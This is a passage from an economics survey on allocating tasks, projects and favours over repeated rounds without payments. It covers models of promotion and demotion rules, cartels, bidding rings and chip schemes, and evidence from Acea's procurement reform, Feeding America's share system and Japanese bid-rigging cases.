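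If results vary by degree instead of being simply good or bad, the principal can treat everything below some cut-off as a failure. She can choose the cut-off that deters the least patient claimants, though de Clippel and colleagues don't know whether another rule would do better in that case.

Two changes to the model put the first-best out of reach.

- If an unqualified claimant does more harm than good on average, the principal wants both claimants to be honest in every round, and no equilibrium achieves this.
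- If Maya succeeds more often than Tom when both are qualified, the principal wants Maya whenever she is qualified. Maya would then always have to be the discerning claimant, so the principal could never demote her.

Fershtman's *Dynamic Delegation* (2017), an earlier paper that fed into this work, lets projects differ in type and claimants specialise. Under one rule, a favoured claimant gets the project if both claimants ask for it or neither does, and keeps this priority until they fail at a project, even one they had not asked for. Fershtman finds that the first-best is attainable only if the claimants are not too specialised. If they are very specialised, the principal can get no useful information from either and has to assign each project by its type. Needs or skills that persist from round to round also make the first-best harder to reach.

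Fershtman also studies a principal who insists on equal prospects for both claimants at the start of every round. This principal can't reach the first-best, because any punishment would make their prospects unequal.

### More than two claimants

With n claimants, the first-best needs n − 1 discerning claimants and one last resort. De Clippel and colleagues show that no equilibrium achieves it if θ is below 1 − (1/n)^(1/(n−1)). A claimant who always applies gets the task with at least the probability that nobody else is qualified, (1 − θ)^(n−1). If n times this probability exceeds 1, the claimants cannot all get this much, because there is only one task per round. At least one of them would therefore do better by always applying.

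The last-resort rule extends naturally. The principal picks at random among the discerning applicants, and a discerning claimant who fails replaces the last resort. Let ρ = (1 − θ)^(n−1) be the last resort's chance of getting the task, and let π = (1 − nρ)/(n − 1) be the extra chance that a discerning claimant has. The rule works if

δ ≥ 1 / (α + (α − β)π).

The table again uses α = 0.9 and β = 0.3.

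| Claimants | Ability below which no rule works | Lowest δ for the last-resort rule at θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 42% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 37% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.95 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.98 |
| 7 | 28% | None |

Adding claimants lowers the ability that the first-best requires, but it also reduces the reward for good standing. With seven able claimants, a discerning one gets only about a sixth of the tasks, and losing that share is too small a penalty given how often honest work fails. If claimants are qualified only half the time, the rule works with five claimants when δ is at least 0.997, but not with four or six.

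A principal could instead rank the claimants and choose the highest-ranked applicant, with the lowest-ranked claimant as the last resort. A claimant who fails drops down the ranking, and those above them keep their places. For any such hierarchy, there is at least one case where the last-resort rule works and the hierarchy does not. A hierarchy that sends anyone who fails straight to the bottom works only where the last-resort rule also works.

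A gentler hierarchy can sometimes do better. De Clippel and colleagues give an example with three claimants in which α = 0.8, β = 0, δ = 5/6 and every claimant is always qualified. The last-resort rule only just works here. If ability falls slightly, it fails, but a hierarchy in which a failing claimant swaps places with the next one down still works. In that hierarchy, the top claimant gets every task, so the second cannot fail and the bottom claimant never moves up. Under the last-resort rule, the last resort moves up as soon as anyone else fails, which makes demotion milder. Nobody knows which rule is best with three or more claimants.

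### Promises to a single claimant

With only one claimant, the principal has nobody to promote in that claimant's place, so she needs another reason to keep her promises. In *Power dynamics in organizations*, Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017) study a principal who rewards a biased agent with power over later decisions.

*The Burden of Past Promises* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2014, an early draft) models a repeated game between a firm's owner and an employee. Each round, the owner either picks a safe project, worth a to each of them, or lets the employee choose. The employee's favourite project is worth B to the employee and b to the owner, while the owner's favourite is worth B to the owner and b to the employee, with B > a > b > 0. The owner's favourite is available only some of the time, and only the employee knows when. If the employee picks their own favourite, the owner can't tell whether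 the owner's favourite was available.

In the owner's best equilibrium, she lets the employee choose at first and keeps track of the choices. If the employee picks the option the owner prefers often enough, she eventually lets them make every decision permanently. If not, she eventually takes back control permanently or ends the relationship. She delays both outcomes for as long as possible, because the employee's information is useless to her after either one. The firm's profits therefore decline even if the employee has behaved well.

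The two endings resemble those of Guo and Hörner's rule, but here the owner has not committed to anything. She keeps her promise because the employee would leave if she broke it, and both would then earn nothing. Suppose the safe project is worth 2 to her and the employee's favourite is worth 1. Taking back control would earn her 2 once and nothing afterwards, while keeping her promise earns her 1 in every round, a discounted total of 1/(1 − δ). She therefore keeps it if δ is at least 0.5.

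The decline occurs only because the owner can neither see which projects are available nor pay the employee. If she could do either, and she and the employee were patient enough, a fixed arrangement would work indefinitely, and she would never have to carry out a threat.

A principal can credibly promise an indefinite reward only if she prefers giving it to ending the relationship. Lipnowski and Ramos (2020), in *Repeated delegation*, study a principal who in each round either freezes spending, which earns both sides nothing, or lets a biased agent decide whether to adopt a project. She rewards restraint by letting the agent adopt some bad projects later, but she can't credibly promise to do so forever. The best equilibria follow a two-stage budget, and the agent loses autonomy over time.

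In Guo and Hörner's example, always supplying the unit still earns the principal 0.02 per round, so she would prefer it to a complete breakdown. If the unit cost 0.55 instead of 0.50, she would lose 0.03 per round and would stop supplying it unless she had committed to continuing.

### Suppliers who can receive payments

The principal should respond to different results when it and the agents can pay each other. *The Allocation of Future Business* (Andrews and Barron, 2016) studies a firm that buys from one of several suppliers each round. Everyone can see which suppliers would be most productive that round, but not how hard the chosen supplier works. The firm can promise bonuses and demand fines, but no court will enforce them. Each supplier sees only its own dealings with the firm.

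Among the day's most productive suppliers, their rule chooses the one that succeeded most recently. A supplier keeps its place in the queue after a failure, and its odds of winning business fall only when a rival gets an order and succeeds. By contrast, De Clippel and colleagues' rule responds only to failure.

The difference comes from what the firm can do without changing its orders. It can punish a failure with a fine or lower pay, which a supplier accepts to keep the relationship. Rewarding success is harder, because the firm might not pay the bonus. If it cheats one supplier, the others don't find out, so it loses only its future business with that supplier. The value of that business to the firm therefore limits the bonus the supplier will believe in. Giving more orders to suppliers that recently succeeded raises this limit when the firm needs it.

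In one of their examples, two suppliers are equally productive 80% of the time, and each is the only productive one 10% of the time. Good output is worth 10, effort costs the supplier 5, and effort raises the chance of good output from 0 to 90%. If the firm ignores past results when it places orders, suppliers will work hard only if δ is at least about 0.74. If it favours the supplier that succeeded most recently, a δ of about 0.63 is enough.

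The firm loses nothing by favouring some suppliers, because it does so only to break ties between equally productive ones. Without ties, the firm would sometimes have to choose a less productive supplier to reward success with extra orders. If every supplier could see how the firm treated the others, they could punish a broken promise together, and the firm would not need favourites.

### Reviewers who like to see projects funded

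Research agencies depend on peer reviewers who may favour particular methods or fields. *Keeping Experts Honest* (Fonseca 2023, revised April 2026) models an agency that consults the same reviewer every round. The reviewer gets a signal of whether a proposal is good and recommends funding or rejection. The agency gains 1 from funding a good project and loses 1 from funding a bad one. The reviewer puts weight λ on the agency's payoff and 1 − λ on seeing the project funded, whether it is good or bad. The agency can't pay the reviewer according to results, but unlike the principals above, it can commit.

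Fonseca finds that a patient agency does best to follow every recommendation until a funded project turns out badly. It then draws lots and, with a fixed probability ε, stops funding anything for good. It sets ε just high enough to deter a false recommendation:

ε = n × g × (1/δ − 1) / (q(1 − q)(2p − 1)),

where q is the share of good proposals, p is the probability that the reviewer's signal is right, n is the probability that the signal is negative, and g is the reviewer's average gain from getting a proposal funded after a negative signal. The more weight the reviewer puts on the agency's payoff, the smaller g is.

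Suppose half of the proposals are good, the signal is right 90% of the time, δ is 0.95 and the reviewer cares only about funding (λ = 0). Then n is 0.5, g is 1 and ε is about 13%. A reviewer who recommends a proposal they believe is bad gains 1 and runs a 12% risk of losing later rounds worth 8.4, so the gain equals the expected loss. An honest reviewer is wrong about a funded project in 5% of rounds and lasts about 150 rounds on average. The agency earns 0.36 per round, compared with 0.40 if it could see the signals itself.

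Whenever signals are noisy and the reviewer is biased enough to need deterring, the agency has to punish some honest mistakes, which wastes good projects. The manager with two employees avoids this waste because she can turn to the other employee, and because even an unqualified employee is better than none.

Fonseca's agency also depends heavily on commitment. Once it has stopped funding, both sides would gain if it resumed, so its threat to stop has the same weakness as an exhausted budget under Guo and Hörner's rule. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) studies repeated advice without commitment. It shows that the decision-maker can reach her best payoff in an ordinary equilibrium, but that no outcome close to it survives if she and the adviser can renegotiate. The efficient outcomes that do survive are usually a compromise between their interests.

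Maya, Tom and their manager would have nothing to renegotiate, because after any failure the manager still gets the first-best, and any change that gave Tom more tasks would give Maya fewer.

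## Groups that punish without a principal

Firms that fix prices, bidders who have agreed not to compete and colleagues who cover for each other have no manager to hand out tasks, unlike the agents in de Clippel and colleagues' model. Each member knows something the others can't see, such as this month's costs or whether they have an afternoon to spare, and may gain by misreporting it. Payments between members could make them honest, but a cartel that pays its members leaves evidence, and colleagues rarely charge each other. Such groups can still change each member's share of future benefits, but they have to enforce the changes themselves.

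### Price wars and market shares

Green and Porter's 1984 model of a cartel relies on a punishment that hurts every member. Each firm secretly chooses how much to produce and sees only the market price, which falls if someone overproduces or if demand is weak. When the price drops below an agreed trigger, all the firms go back to competing for a fixed number of periods. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so only weak demand sets off a price war. The firms still carry out the punishment, because ignoring low prices would give each a reason to overproduce.

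A price war destroys profit. A cartel can instead shift profit from one member to another, which still gives the member that would lose out a reason to be honest, without necessarily reducing total profit. To do this, the firms need a record that distinguishes them, such as each firm's statements about its own costs, which a market price doesn't provide.

In Athey and Bagwell's 2001 model, two firms privately learn each period whether their costs are high or low, then report them to each other. The cartel earns most if the low-cost firm serves the whole market at the monopoly price. Suppose buyers will pay 10, each firm's cost is 2 or 6 with equal odds, and the firms split the market when they report the same cost. An honest high-cost firm earns 1 on average. If it claims a low cost, it takes the whole market from a high-cost rival and half from a low-cost one, for an average of 3, so lying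 gains it 2. A low-cost firm gains 4 by reporting truthfully instead of claiming a high cost. For both types to report truthfully, a claim of low cost must therefore reduce later profits by between 2 and 4.

The firms can deter misreports by adjusting market shares. A firm that took the whole market gives up its half the next time both report the same cost. That half is worth 4 if both costs are low and 2 if both are high, or 3 on average, so honest reporting is more profitable if the firms are patient enough.

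The transfer doesn't reduce the cartel's total profit, which is the same whoever serves the market when costs are equal. Carrasco and Fuchs explain in *From Equals to Despots* that this is why Athey and Bagwell's firms can earn full monopoly profits at a discount factor below 1, while most groups can only get close to their best outcome. The method requires firms to be able to split the market unequally while charging the same price. Buyers pay 10 throughout, even when both firms could supply them at a cost of 2.

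### Bidders who take turns

Two bidders meet in a long series of auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each values each item at 10 or 2 with equal odds, independently of the other. If they compete, each gains 2 per auction on average and the seller receives 4. If they take strict turns and bid almost nothing, each gains 3. If the one with the higher value always won for almost nothing, each would gain 4.

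Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn showed in 2004 that a bidding ring can do better than both competition and strict rotation by making each winner less likely to win later. In Aoyagi's papers of 2003 and 2007, recent winners stand aside for several auctions, and the ring picks the recent loser who values the item most. In the 2007 paper, a mediator also passes messages between the bidders, and a ring can then reach the efficient outcome in a large class of auctions.

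*Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors* (Olszewski and Safronov, 2018) describes a simpler scheme for two bidders. Before each auction, they tell each other whether their value is high or low. The one with the higher value wins, or they toss a coin if the values are equal. The chosen winner bids slightly more than zero and the other bids zero. Both start with the same number of chips, and the winner of each auction gives one to the loser. The chips can simply be a shared tally. A bidder with no chips must lose the next auction, whatever their value, and so receives a chip.

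Claiming a high value instead of a low one raises a bidder's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. This is worth 1 to a bidder with a value of 2 and 5 to one with a value of 10, the same range as in North's case. The claim also uses one chip on average. For patient bidders, a chip is worth between 2, the gain from winning an auction regardless of their value, and 4, the loss from having to sit one out. A bidder therefore claims a high value only when it is true.

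With ten chips in total, one bidder has none in 10% of auctions, and the item may then go to the bidder who values it less. Together, the two bidders gain an average of 7.8 per auction, out of a possible 8.

Nobody can prove that a bidder falsely claimed a high value, so the ring charges the same chip for every win and carries on. But everyone sees who won, so a bidder who loses the toss and outbids the chosen winner is caught. Both bidders then permanently go back to competing. The offender gains at most 10 once and loses about 2 in every later auction, a loss with a present value of about 38 at δ = 0.95.

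The ring can punish open breaches harshly because nobody commits one by bad luck. Ending cooperation over a suspicious claim would be a mistake, since half of all honest claims are high. The threat against open breaches also requires an outcome that both sides dislike and neither can escape alone, which here is competition.

The scheme gives the item to the right bidder nearly every time, but the seller receives almost nothing instead of 4. When a public agency asks firms to bid for a contract, such a ring makes the agency pay too much. Lowering later chances of winning makes cartel members honest with each other for the same reason that it makes food banks honest with headquarters, but honesty within a cartel harms buyers.

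### Penalty cards

A fixed transfer of one chip works when each bidder has only two possible values. With more values, the ring would have to take different numbers of chips for different claims, and Olszewski and Safronov show that simple chips may then fall short of the efficient outcome however patient the players are. Their earlier paper, *Penalty-card strategies in repeated games* (Olszewski and Safronov, 2015), solves this by letting reports change the odds of a penalty. They borrowed the idea from the cards referees hand out in sport.

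The rules are as follows.

1. One member at a time holds cards. A random member starts with one.
2. In each round, members report their private information and do whatever is best for the group given the reports.
3. They then draw lots in public. On average, a member with k cards gets another with probability k/(2(k + 1)) and has all of them cancelled with probability 1/(2(k + 1)). In the other half of rounds nothing changes. After a cancellation, another member receives a first card.
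4. A member who reaches the limit of n cards goes on suspension for M rounds on average. During that time, everyone does what is best for the other members. The suspended member then returns with n − 1 cards.
5. If anyone does something that the reports and the cards don't allow, all members switch permanently to an equilibrium that each of them likes less than cooperation.

These odds keep the average number of cards constant. For example, a member with three cards has a 37.5% chance of gaining one and a 12.5% chance of losing all three. Olszewski and Safronov report that the proof failed with other odds they tried, because cards came either so fast that members spent too much time suspended or so slowly that members had too little reason to be honest.

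A member's report shifts later chances of winning by amounts that copy a payment scheme d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published in 1979. Like the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, this scheme charges people for the harm their reports do to others, but it bases the charge on the average harm and pays people whose reports benefit others on average.

If one of the two bidders claims a value of 10, the other can expect 2.5 from the auction. If the first claims 2, the other can expect 5.5. The average is 4, so the scheme would charge a bidder 1.5 for claiming 10 and pay 1.5 for claiming 2.

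Now suppose the bidders can't use money and one of them holds three cards. A fourth card would reduce this bidder's later utility by 20 in today's terms, and a cancellation would raise it by 60.

| Holder's claim | Chance of a fourth card | Chance of cancellation | Change in later utility compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value | 41.25% | 11.25% | −1.5 |
| Low value | 33.75% | 13.75% | +1.5 |

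A high claim makes a fourth card 3.75 percentage points more likely than average, which lowers the bidder's expected payoff by 0.75. It also makes a cancellation 1.25 points less likely, which lowers the payoff by another 0.75. Together these losses equal the charge under the monetary scheme. If a card mattered more, a smaller change in the odds would produce the same loss.

Members without cards face the same kind of penalty. If one of them makes a report that helps the others, the current holder becomes more likely to get another card. This benefits the reporting member, because the cards are then less likely to pass to them.

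When needs persist, a report of high need also changes what the others expect next round, and members might misreport to influence those expectations. A member's later odds of winning therefore have to reflect more than the harm a report does to the others today. Olszewski and Safronov also count the report's expected effect on the others over a fixed number of later rounds. Effects beyond that are too small to change anyone's behaviour.

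### Why patience only brings the group close

Under this rule, cooperation is inefficient only while someone is suspended. Raising the limit on cards makes suspensions rarer, but only patient members will respond to a suspension that may be hundreds of rounds away. Olszewski and Safronov prove that the group can get arbitrarily close to the efficient outcome as the discount factor approaches 1. They do not quantify the loss at any particular discount factor.

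The approach can be very slow. Their successor paper, *Efficient chip strategies in repeated games* (Olszewski and Safronov, 2018), uses chips with adjustable odds. On average, each of two players has a one-third chance of gaining a chip from the other and a one-third chance of losing one. Reports shift these chances as they do with cards. A player who runs out of chips is suspended for M rounds. The table compares the two schemes for two very patient players and ten-round suspensions.

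| Limit on cards, or total number of chips | Rounds with a suspension under cards | Rounds with a suspension under chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52% | 26% |
| 200 | 42% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 35% | 0.3% |

Cards do worse because a member near the limit has trouble moving away from it. With a limit of 20, only one holder in 20 is ever suspended, but that holder is suspended 20 times on average before a cancellation. The share of rounds that are efficient grows only with the logarithm of the limit. But with more than two members, the results for adjustable chips require stronger assumptions, since several members may share the burden or benefit of a favour.

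Most groups never reach full efficiency, however patient their members are. Carrasco and Fuchs explain why with a model in which members must repeatedly agree on one action, such as the interest rate of a monetary union. Each member is tempted to exaggerate their position to pull the decision their way. If the group always chose the efficient action, today's reports could not affect later decisions, so honesty would have to be each member's best choice even in a single round, and it isn't. Letting today's reports change later decisions keeps members honest but makes those decisions slightly worse.

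The best rule in Carrasco and Fuchs's model gives more weight to a member who reports an extreme position and reduces that member's influence later. Over time, the group drifts towards letting one member decide everything, even though all members started as equals. This resembles the polarisation of Guo and Hörner's single claimant and differs from penalty cards, under which every suspension ends.

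### Favours between colleagues

Möbius brought chips into this literature with a model of favours published in 2001. A favour benefits the receiver more than it burdens the giver, but nobody can tell whether a colleague who doesn't help was unable or unwilling. Under a chip rule, each person starts with some chips, does a favour whenever they can for anyone who has a chip, and receives a chip in return. Someone who runs out gets no more favours until they do one. A person's chip count roughly represents their promised utility.

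Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, each have a 25% chance of a free afternoon in any given week, but never both in the same week. A free afternoon is worth 1 to the person who has it if they keep it, or 2 to the other if they spend it helping. Their joint value averages 1 a week if both always help and 0.5 if neither ever does.

Suppose each person starts with one chip and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If Ana has no chips, earning one raises her later utility by 1.18 in today's terms, so she gives up an afternoon worth 1. If she already has one, a second chip adds only 0.89, because she can't use it until she has spent the first. So she keeps the afternoon, and the scheme with two chips fails.

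With one chip between them, the colleagues take turns doing favours. This works if δ is at least 0.8. A chip is then worth more, but whoever holds it does no favours until the other has a free afternoon.

| Chips in total | Lowest δ that works | Long-run joint value per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.95 |

More chips are better as long as both people honour them, because the chips run out less often. But someone who already holds nearly all the chips has to wait a long time before another one makes any difference, so impatience limits the number. Kawahara (2019), in *The Chip Strategies Approximately Achieve Efficiency at the Optimal Rate*, proves that this limit grows in proportion to 1/√(1 − δ), while the loss falls in proportion to √(1 − δ). At δ = 0.99, Ana and Ben can use six chips and lose 7% of the possible value. At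 δ = 0.9975, they can use twelve and lose 4%. Kawahara also shows that no equilibrium in which people respond only to public events reduces the loss at a faster rate.

Better rules can still reduce the loss at a given level of patience. Guo and Hörner report that, according to Hauser and Hopenhayn, counting every favour equally can reduce the surplus by up to 30%. In *Trading Favors*, Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008) find that the best rule differs from simple chips. Under the best rule, a favour is exchanged for fewer future favours as a person's entitlement grows. A person who is behind also gradually recovers during periods when nobody does any favours, which they call forgiveness.

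Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, also find that debts should shrink in quiet periods. With a single chip, Ben does nothing for Ana while she owes him a favour. If her debt shrinks after every quiet week, Ben has a reason to spend part of a free afternoon helping her, because the week then doesn't count as quiet. They find that a new relationship can often begin with a "honeymoon", a first round in which both are willing to give everything because neither has debts yet.

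### When hurting everyone works better

Ana and Ben could punish each other as firms do in a price war. After a quiet week, they would draw lots and, with some probability, permanently stop doing favours. For Ana to give up an afternoon worth 1, a quiet week must lower her expected later utility by 1, and it lowers Ben's by the same amount. Half of all weeks are quiet even when both are honest, so each loses 0.5 a week on average. This cancels the 0.5 each would get from mutual help, and they would do better to keep their afternoons. Greater patience reduces the loss from chips but not this loss.

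The result changes if quiet weeks are rare. Suppose each has a free afternoon 45% of the time, so that only 10% of weeks are quiet. Full cooperation would give each of them 0.9 a week, and the punishments would reduce that by 0.1, leaving 0.8. At δ = 0.9, they can use only two chips, which gives each about 0.76. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell also find that a shared punishment can do better than trading favours when it rarely falls on honest people, and that it fails completely when false alarms are common.

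Members can also leave, as when a firm in a cartel starts competing or a colleague finds other friends. Caro Burnett and Carrasco's *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking* studies two people who repeatedly make joint decisions under a rule that must always keep both willing to stay. This limits how far the rule can reduce either person's later influence, and the outcome stays a fixed distance from efficiency however patient they are.

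## Evidence from procurement, food banks and experiments

Acea, the utility that supplies Rome with power and water, once had contractors who met only about a quarter of its safety and quality standards. The contracts included penalties, but Acea never enforced them because the Italian courts worked so badly. After several deadly accidents, it made a contractor's chance of winning again depend on past performance, the incentive that all these models rely on. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) studied the results in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*.

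### Suppliers whose past work counts

In October 2007, Acea's engineers began to inspect randomly chosen work sites each week, marking items on a list of 136 as pass or fail. In December, Acea told its suppliers that the results would count in future auctions. Each supplier would have an index between 0 and 1 based on its inspections over the past 12 months. The index would make up 25% of the supplier's score in an auction, and the discount the supplier offered on the official price would make up the other 75%.

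Under this formula, ten points on the index are worth 3.3 percentage points of discount. A supplier that stayed at 25% compliance while its rivals reached 90% would have to offer a discount about 22 percentage points larger to match them. The average winning discount before the reform was about 22%, so such a supplier would have had to offer about twice that.

Compliance rose from 25% before the announcement to more than 80% before the first scored auction, and then settled at about 90%. Suppliers improved most on the items with the most weight in the index, which suggests they were responding to the scores and not just to being watched. Blackouts also became rarer and shorter than at other Italian utilities, by about 43 minutes per customer a year. (The paper prints "hours", but its valuation of this benefit at €6.6 million is consistent only with minutes.) Acea's water business, which had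 no index, didn't improve.

Prices give more direct evidence that suppliers valued their later chances of winning. The last column of the table compares Acea's winning discounts with those in other utilities' auctions for similar work.

| Period | Compliance | Winning discount, compared with before the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2007 | About 25% | |
| Acea explains the new system (to early 2009) | Rising steeply | 6 to 7 points larger |
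| Waiting for scored auctions (to mid-2010) | Above 80% | About the same |
| Scored auctions (to mid-2011) | About 90% | 3 to 5 points larger |
| Price-only auctions again | About 90% | 6 to 8 points larger |

Acea could inspect only suppliers that were working for it, so a supplier needed to win contracts to build up its index. In the first phase, suppliers therefore gave up more than €30,000 on an average contract to improve their later chances of winning. Once most of them had a good index, they had less reason to do so, and discounts shrank again. An earlier version of the study, by Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016), also found that prices fell and then rose, with no significant change overall.

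The later discounts are harder to interpret because the auction rules had also changed. Andreyanov and colleagues estimate that scoring cut the winner's profit by about 12%, because low-cost suppliers had to compete with high-quality ones and both bid more aggressively. This would explain why Acea paid almost nothing extra for the better work, and why its suppliers disliked the system.

Acea dropped the scored auctions in 2011, after complaints from suppliers and doubts about whether the law allowed it to score bidders and not just bids. Compliance stayed at about 90% until the data end in 2017, which suggests that suppliers were not complying only to protect their later chances of winning. Inspectors could now suspend work after serious failures, and suppliers had probably made improvements that they had no reason to undo. The study shows that a credible announcement can change behaviour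 quickly, but not how much the threat of lower odds contributed to compliance in later years.

The Acea study also covers a single company, with only about two months of inspections before the announcement. Acea was checking how well suppliers worked, not whether they had reported their costs or abilities truthfully. A supplier that cuts corners and a claimant who exaggerates both weigh a gain today against a lower chance of winning later, but a supplier can repair its record by working better on the next job.

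### Whether a record shuts out newcomers

A new supplier has no record, so a buyer who rewards good records may keep choosing the same few suppliers. Acea gave any supplier with fewer than seven inspections in the past year the average index of the bidders in that auction.

This protects newcomers, but also poor performers who can return under a new name. The lowest index in the scored auctions that Andreyanov and colleagues analysed was about 76 out of 100. If a supplier with that index faced rivals who averaged 90, it could gain the equivalent of 4.7 points of discount by registering a new company. A lower starting index would remove this incentive but make entry harder. Friedman and Resnick found the same dilemma in online communities.

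Auctions still drew about 11 bids each after the announcement, but from fewer suppliers. Of the 70 suppliers that had bid before, 36 never bid again, and only three new ones appeared. The departures were spread over time rather than clustered around the announcement, and most of the change happened while Acea still awarded contracts on price alone, when a poor index couldn't yet hurt a supplier's chances of winning. Scored auctions lasted only about a year, too short to show whether they would have kept newcomers out.

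*Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) isolates the effect of rewarding past performance in a laboratory experiment, in which participants competed on price and quality in a repeated procurement game. Some rules that rewarded past performance deterred entry, but well-designed ones increased both entry and quality.

### Food banks that pay with later purchases

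Feeding America lets food banks bid shares for loads without checking whether they need them or penalizing exaggeration. A bank that wins has fewer shares left, so the system provides evidence about pricing claims but not about punishing misreports.

Under Feeding America's old queue, a food bank that reached the front was offered a load, and refusing it counted against the bank's place in the queue just as accepting it did. Declining food it didn't need therefore did not improve its later chances. The Idaho food bank was offered potatoes when its warehouse was already full of them. Under the new system, a bank that doesn't bid keeps its shares for later loads.

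Feeding America hands out shares according to poverty in each food bank's area, so a bank can't get more by overstating its needs. Every night it also redistributes the shares that banks spent that day. An average bank gets back about 1/210 of what it spends, so winning a load reduces what it can spend later by almost the full price.

The banks used the system to trade across time as well as with each other. Prendergast calls a bank "food rich" if it spends more than average on expensive food such as cereal, and "food poor" if it spends less. Over five years, the food-poor banks took about 20% more of the cheaper foods than the queue would have given them. Over any two months the difference was 94%, because a bank that was short of staples in one season was often well stocked in the next.

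Some well-stocked banks also held back altogether and left shares unspent. This lowered prices for the others, and the food-poor banks got 66% more of the cheaper foods and 10% more of the expensive ones than before. In the models, the principal tries to get claimants with little need to stand aside, and these banks did so without reporting their stocks to anyone.

Food banks could also auction their own surplus food and keep the shares they earned. They supplied about 12 million pounds of food a year this way, and it sold for 50% more than the average load.

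Two studies estimate the total gain, using different methods.

- Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, compared what banks received before and after the change. The reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and shorter journeys saved another $16 million. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones.
- Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, estimated each bank's needs from its bids in 26,617 auctions between 2014 and 2017, then simulated the old queue with the same banks. The new system was worth as much as 32.7% more food, and 87.9% of banks were better off.

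Only part of this gain comes from pricing. Altmann simulated a system that auctioned loads one at a time, as they arrived, and found that letting banks bid accounted for 36% of the improvement, or about 12 of the 32.7 points. Another 48% came from offering many loads at once, so that a bank could see the whole day's food before choosing. A principal who introduced prices but kept offering items one by one would miss that larger part.

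Altmann's data also contradict the assumption in most of the models that a claimant's needs are independent from round to round. After winning a load, a bank bids less often for similar food, even when the price is close to zero, and starts again once it has given the food out. Differences in stocks explain 93% of the variation in bidding that the model's other variables don't explain. A bank holds back partly to save shares and partly because it already has similar food in stock, so a simple count of its bids would overstate the effect of prices.

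Neither study shows how much food banks would have exaggerated if the organization had asked them what they needed, because Feeding America never tried this. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds after the change, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much of that rise the new system caused.

Prendergast attributes the success of the shares mainly to two features. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that misses out today doesn't wait long for another chance. Food banks also expect to stay in the system indefinitely. In the models' terms, they have a high discount factor and no known last round. The system is still running after 20 years, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

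### Bidding rings that take turns

*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) uses the court record of a ring of building contractors in the town of Kumatori, Japan. The members shared out public projects in a set order to even out their work, and the winning bid averaged about 97% of the highest price the town would accept. After the police broke up the ring in 2007, the average fell to about 77%.

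In 2006, the town invited five members to bid for a housing project with a maximum price of 657 million yen, about 17 times the usual size. The ring's director wanted it for his own firm. The project's size made breaking the agreement unusually tempting, so the ring took extra precautions.

1. After the town's briefing, the ring collected the building plans from the other four bidders, so that they couldn't estimate the cost. It returned them the day before the auction.
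2. On the day, an intermediary showed each of the four a slip of paper with the amount to bid, which was always above 700 million yen.
3. The director's firm bid 630 million without telling them. The court found that the ring had chosen the high losing bids to make its winning bid hard to guess.

Kawai and colleagues' calibration shows why secrecy mattered. They assume that costs are 75% of the maximum price, or 493 million yen. A member who knew about the bid of 630 million could have bid slightly less and earned about 137 million. Losing all later turns would have cost the most tempted member only about 83 million, so that threat would not have deterred a member who knew the bid. With the bid secret, the threat works if a member who bids about 630 million has no more than a 60% chance of winning, because 60% of 137 million is about 83 million. The town published every bid, so the others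 would have noticed even a failed attempt and could have punished it.

In the calibrated model, such secrecy raises the ring's profits by about 56%. But the direct evidence for it comes from a single auction, the one for the housing project, where the gap between the two lowest bids was 11.4% of the maximum price. In the ring's other auctions in the data, the gap was never more than 4%.

The rotation was also less regular than in the model. Between 2003 and 2007, each of the nine firms in the group eligible for these projects won between 4 and 12 contracts, and the total value per firm ranged from 48 million to 759 million yen. The study assumes the punishment, a permanent return to competition. The court instead described in detail how the ring kept members from being tempted to cheat.

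Ishii (2008), in *Collusion in Repeated Procurement Auction*, traced occasional bidding wars over paving contracts in Ibaraki, another Japanese city, to firms outside the ring, so price wars aren't necessarily punishments either. Inside the ring, the next winner tended to be a firm that had gone a long time without winning and had won little in total. Ishii (2009), in *Favor exchange in collusion*, found that a ring in Naha chose its winners by the favours they had done for other members. Both patterns are more consistent with a running account of what the group owes each member than with a fixed order of winners.

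These studies already had grounds to suspect collusion, but firms may also take turns innocently, because a firm that has just won a contract may be too busy to bid low for the next. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) separates the two explanations by looking only at auctions in which the two lowest bids were almost equal. If firms compete, which of the two wins is nearly a matter of luck, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have equally full order books on average. If a ring is rotating wins, the narrow winners will have emptier order books.

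Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto, in *A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, applied this test in five places and found such a difference in Indonesia. They estimate that at least 3% of all auctions there, and 5% of online auctions, were not competitive. The test can show that a recent win lowers a firm's odds of winning again, but not what happens to a firm that refuses to step aside.

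The best evidence on punishment comes from Japanese public procurement, where minimum prices made punishment milder. When a bidding ring breaks up, its members may undercut each other until none of them makes a profit. A minimum price stops this earlier, so a member that breaks the agreement has less to lose. In *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids*, Chassang and Ortner (2019) predicted that a minimum price could therefore weaken a ring and lower winning bids, and the procurement data matched this prediction. A minimum price would be unlikely to lower bids without collusion, so the result is good evidence that some rings relied on the threat of a price war.

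### Experiments on audits and rewards

An experimenter can set the chance and the consequences of an audit exactly. Henderson (2024), in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, recruited people online for a two-minute task based on a coin flip. In the basic version, reporting heads paid $0.50 and reporting tails paid $1, so the 815 people whose coin showed heads could earn more by lying. Other versions added an audit that could punish a liar, reward an honest person or do either. The table shows the average gain from lying in each version.

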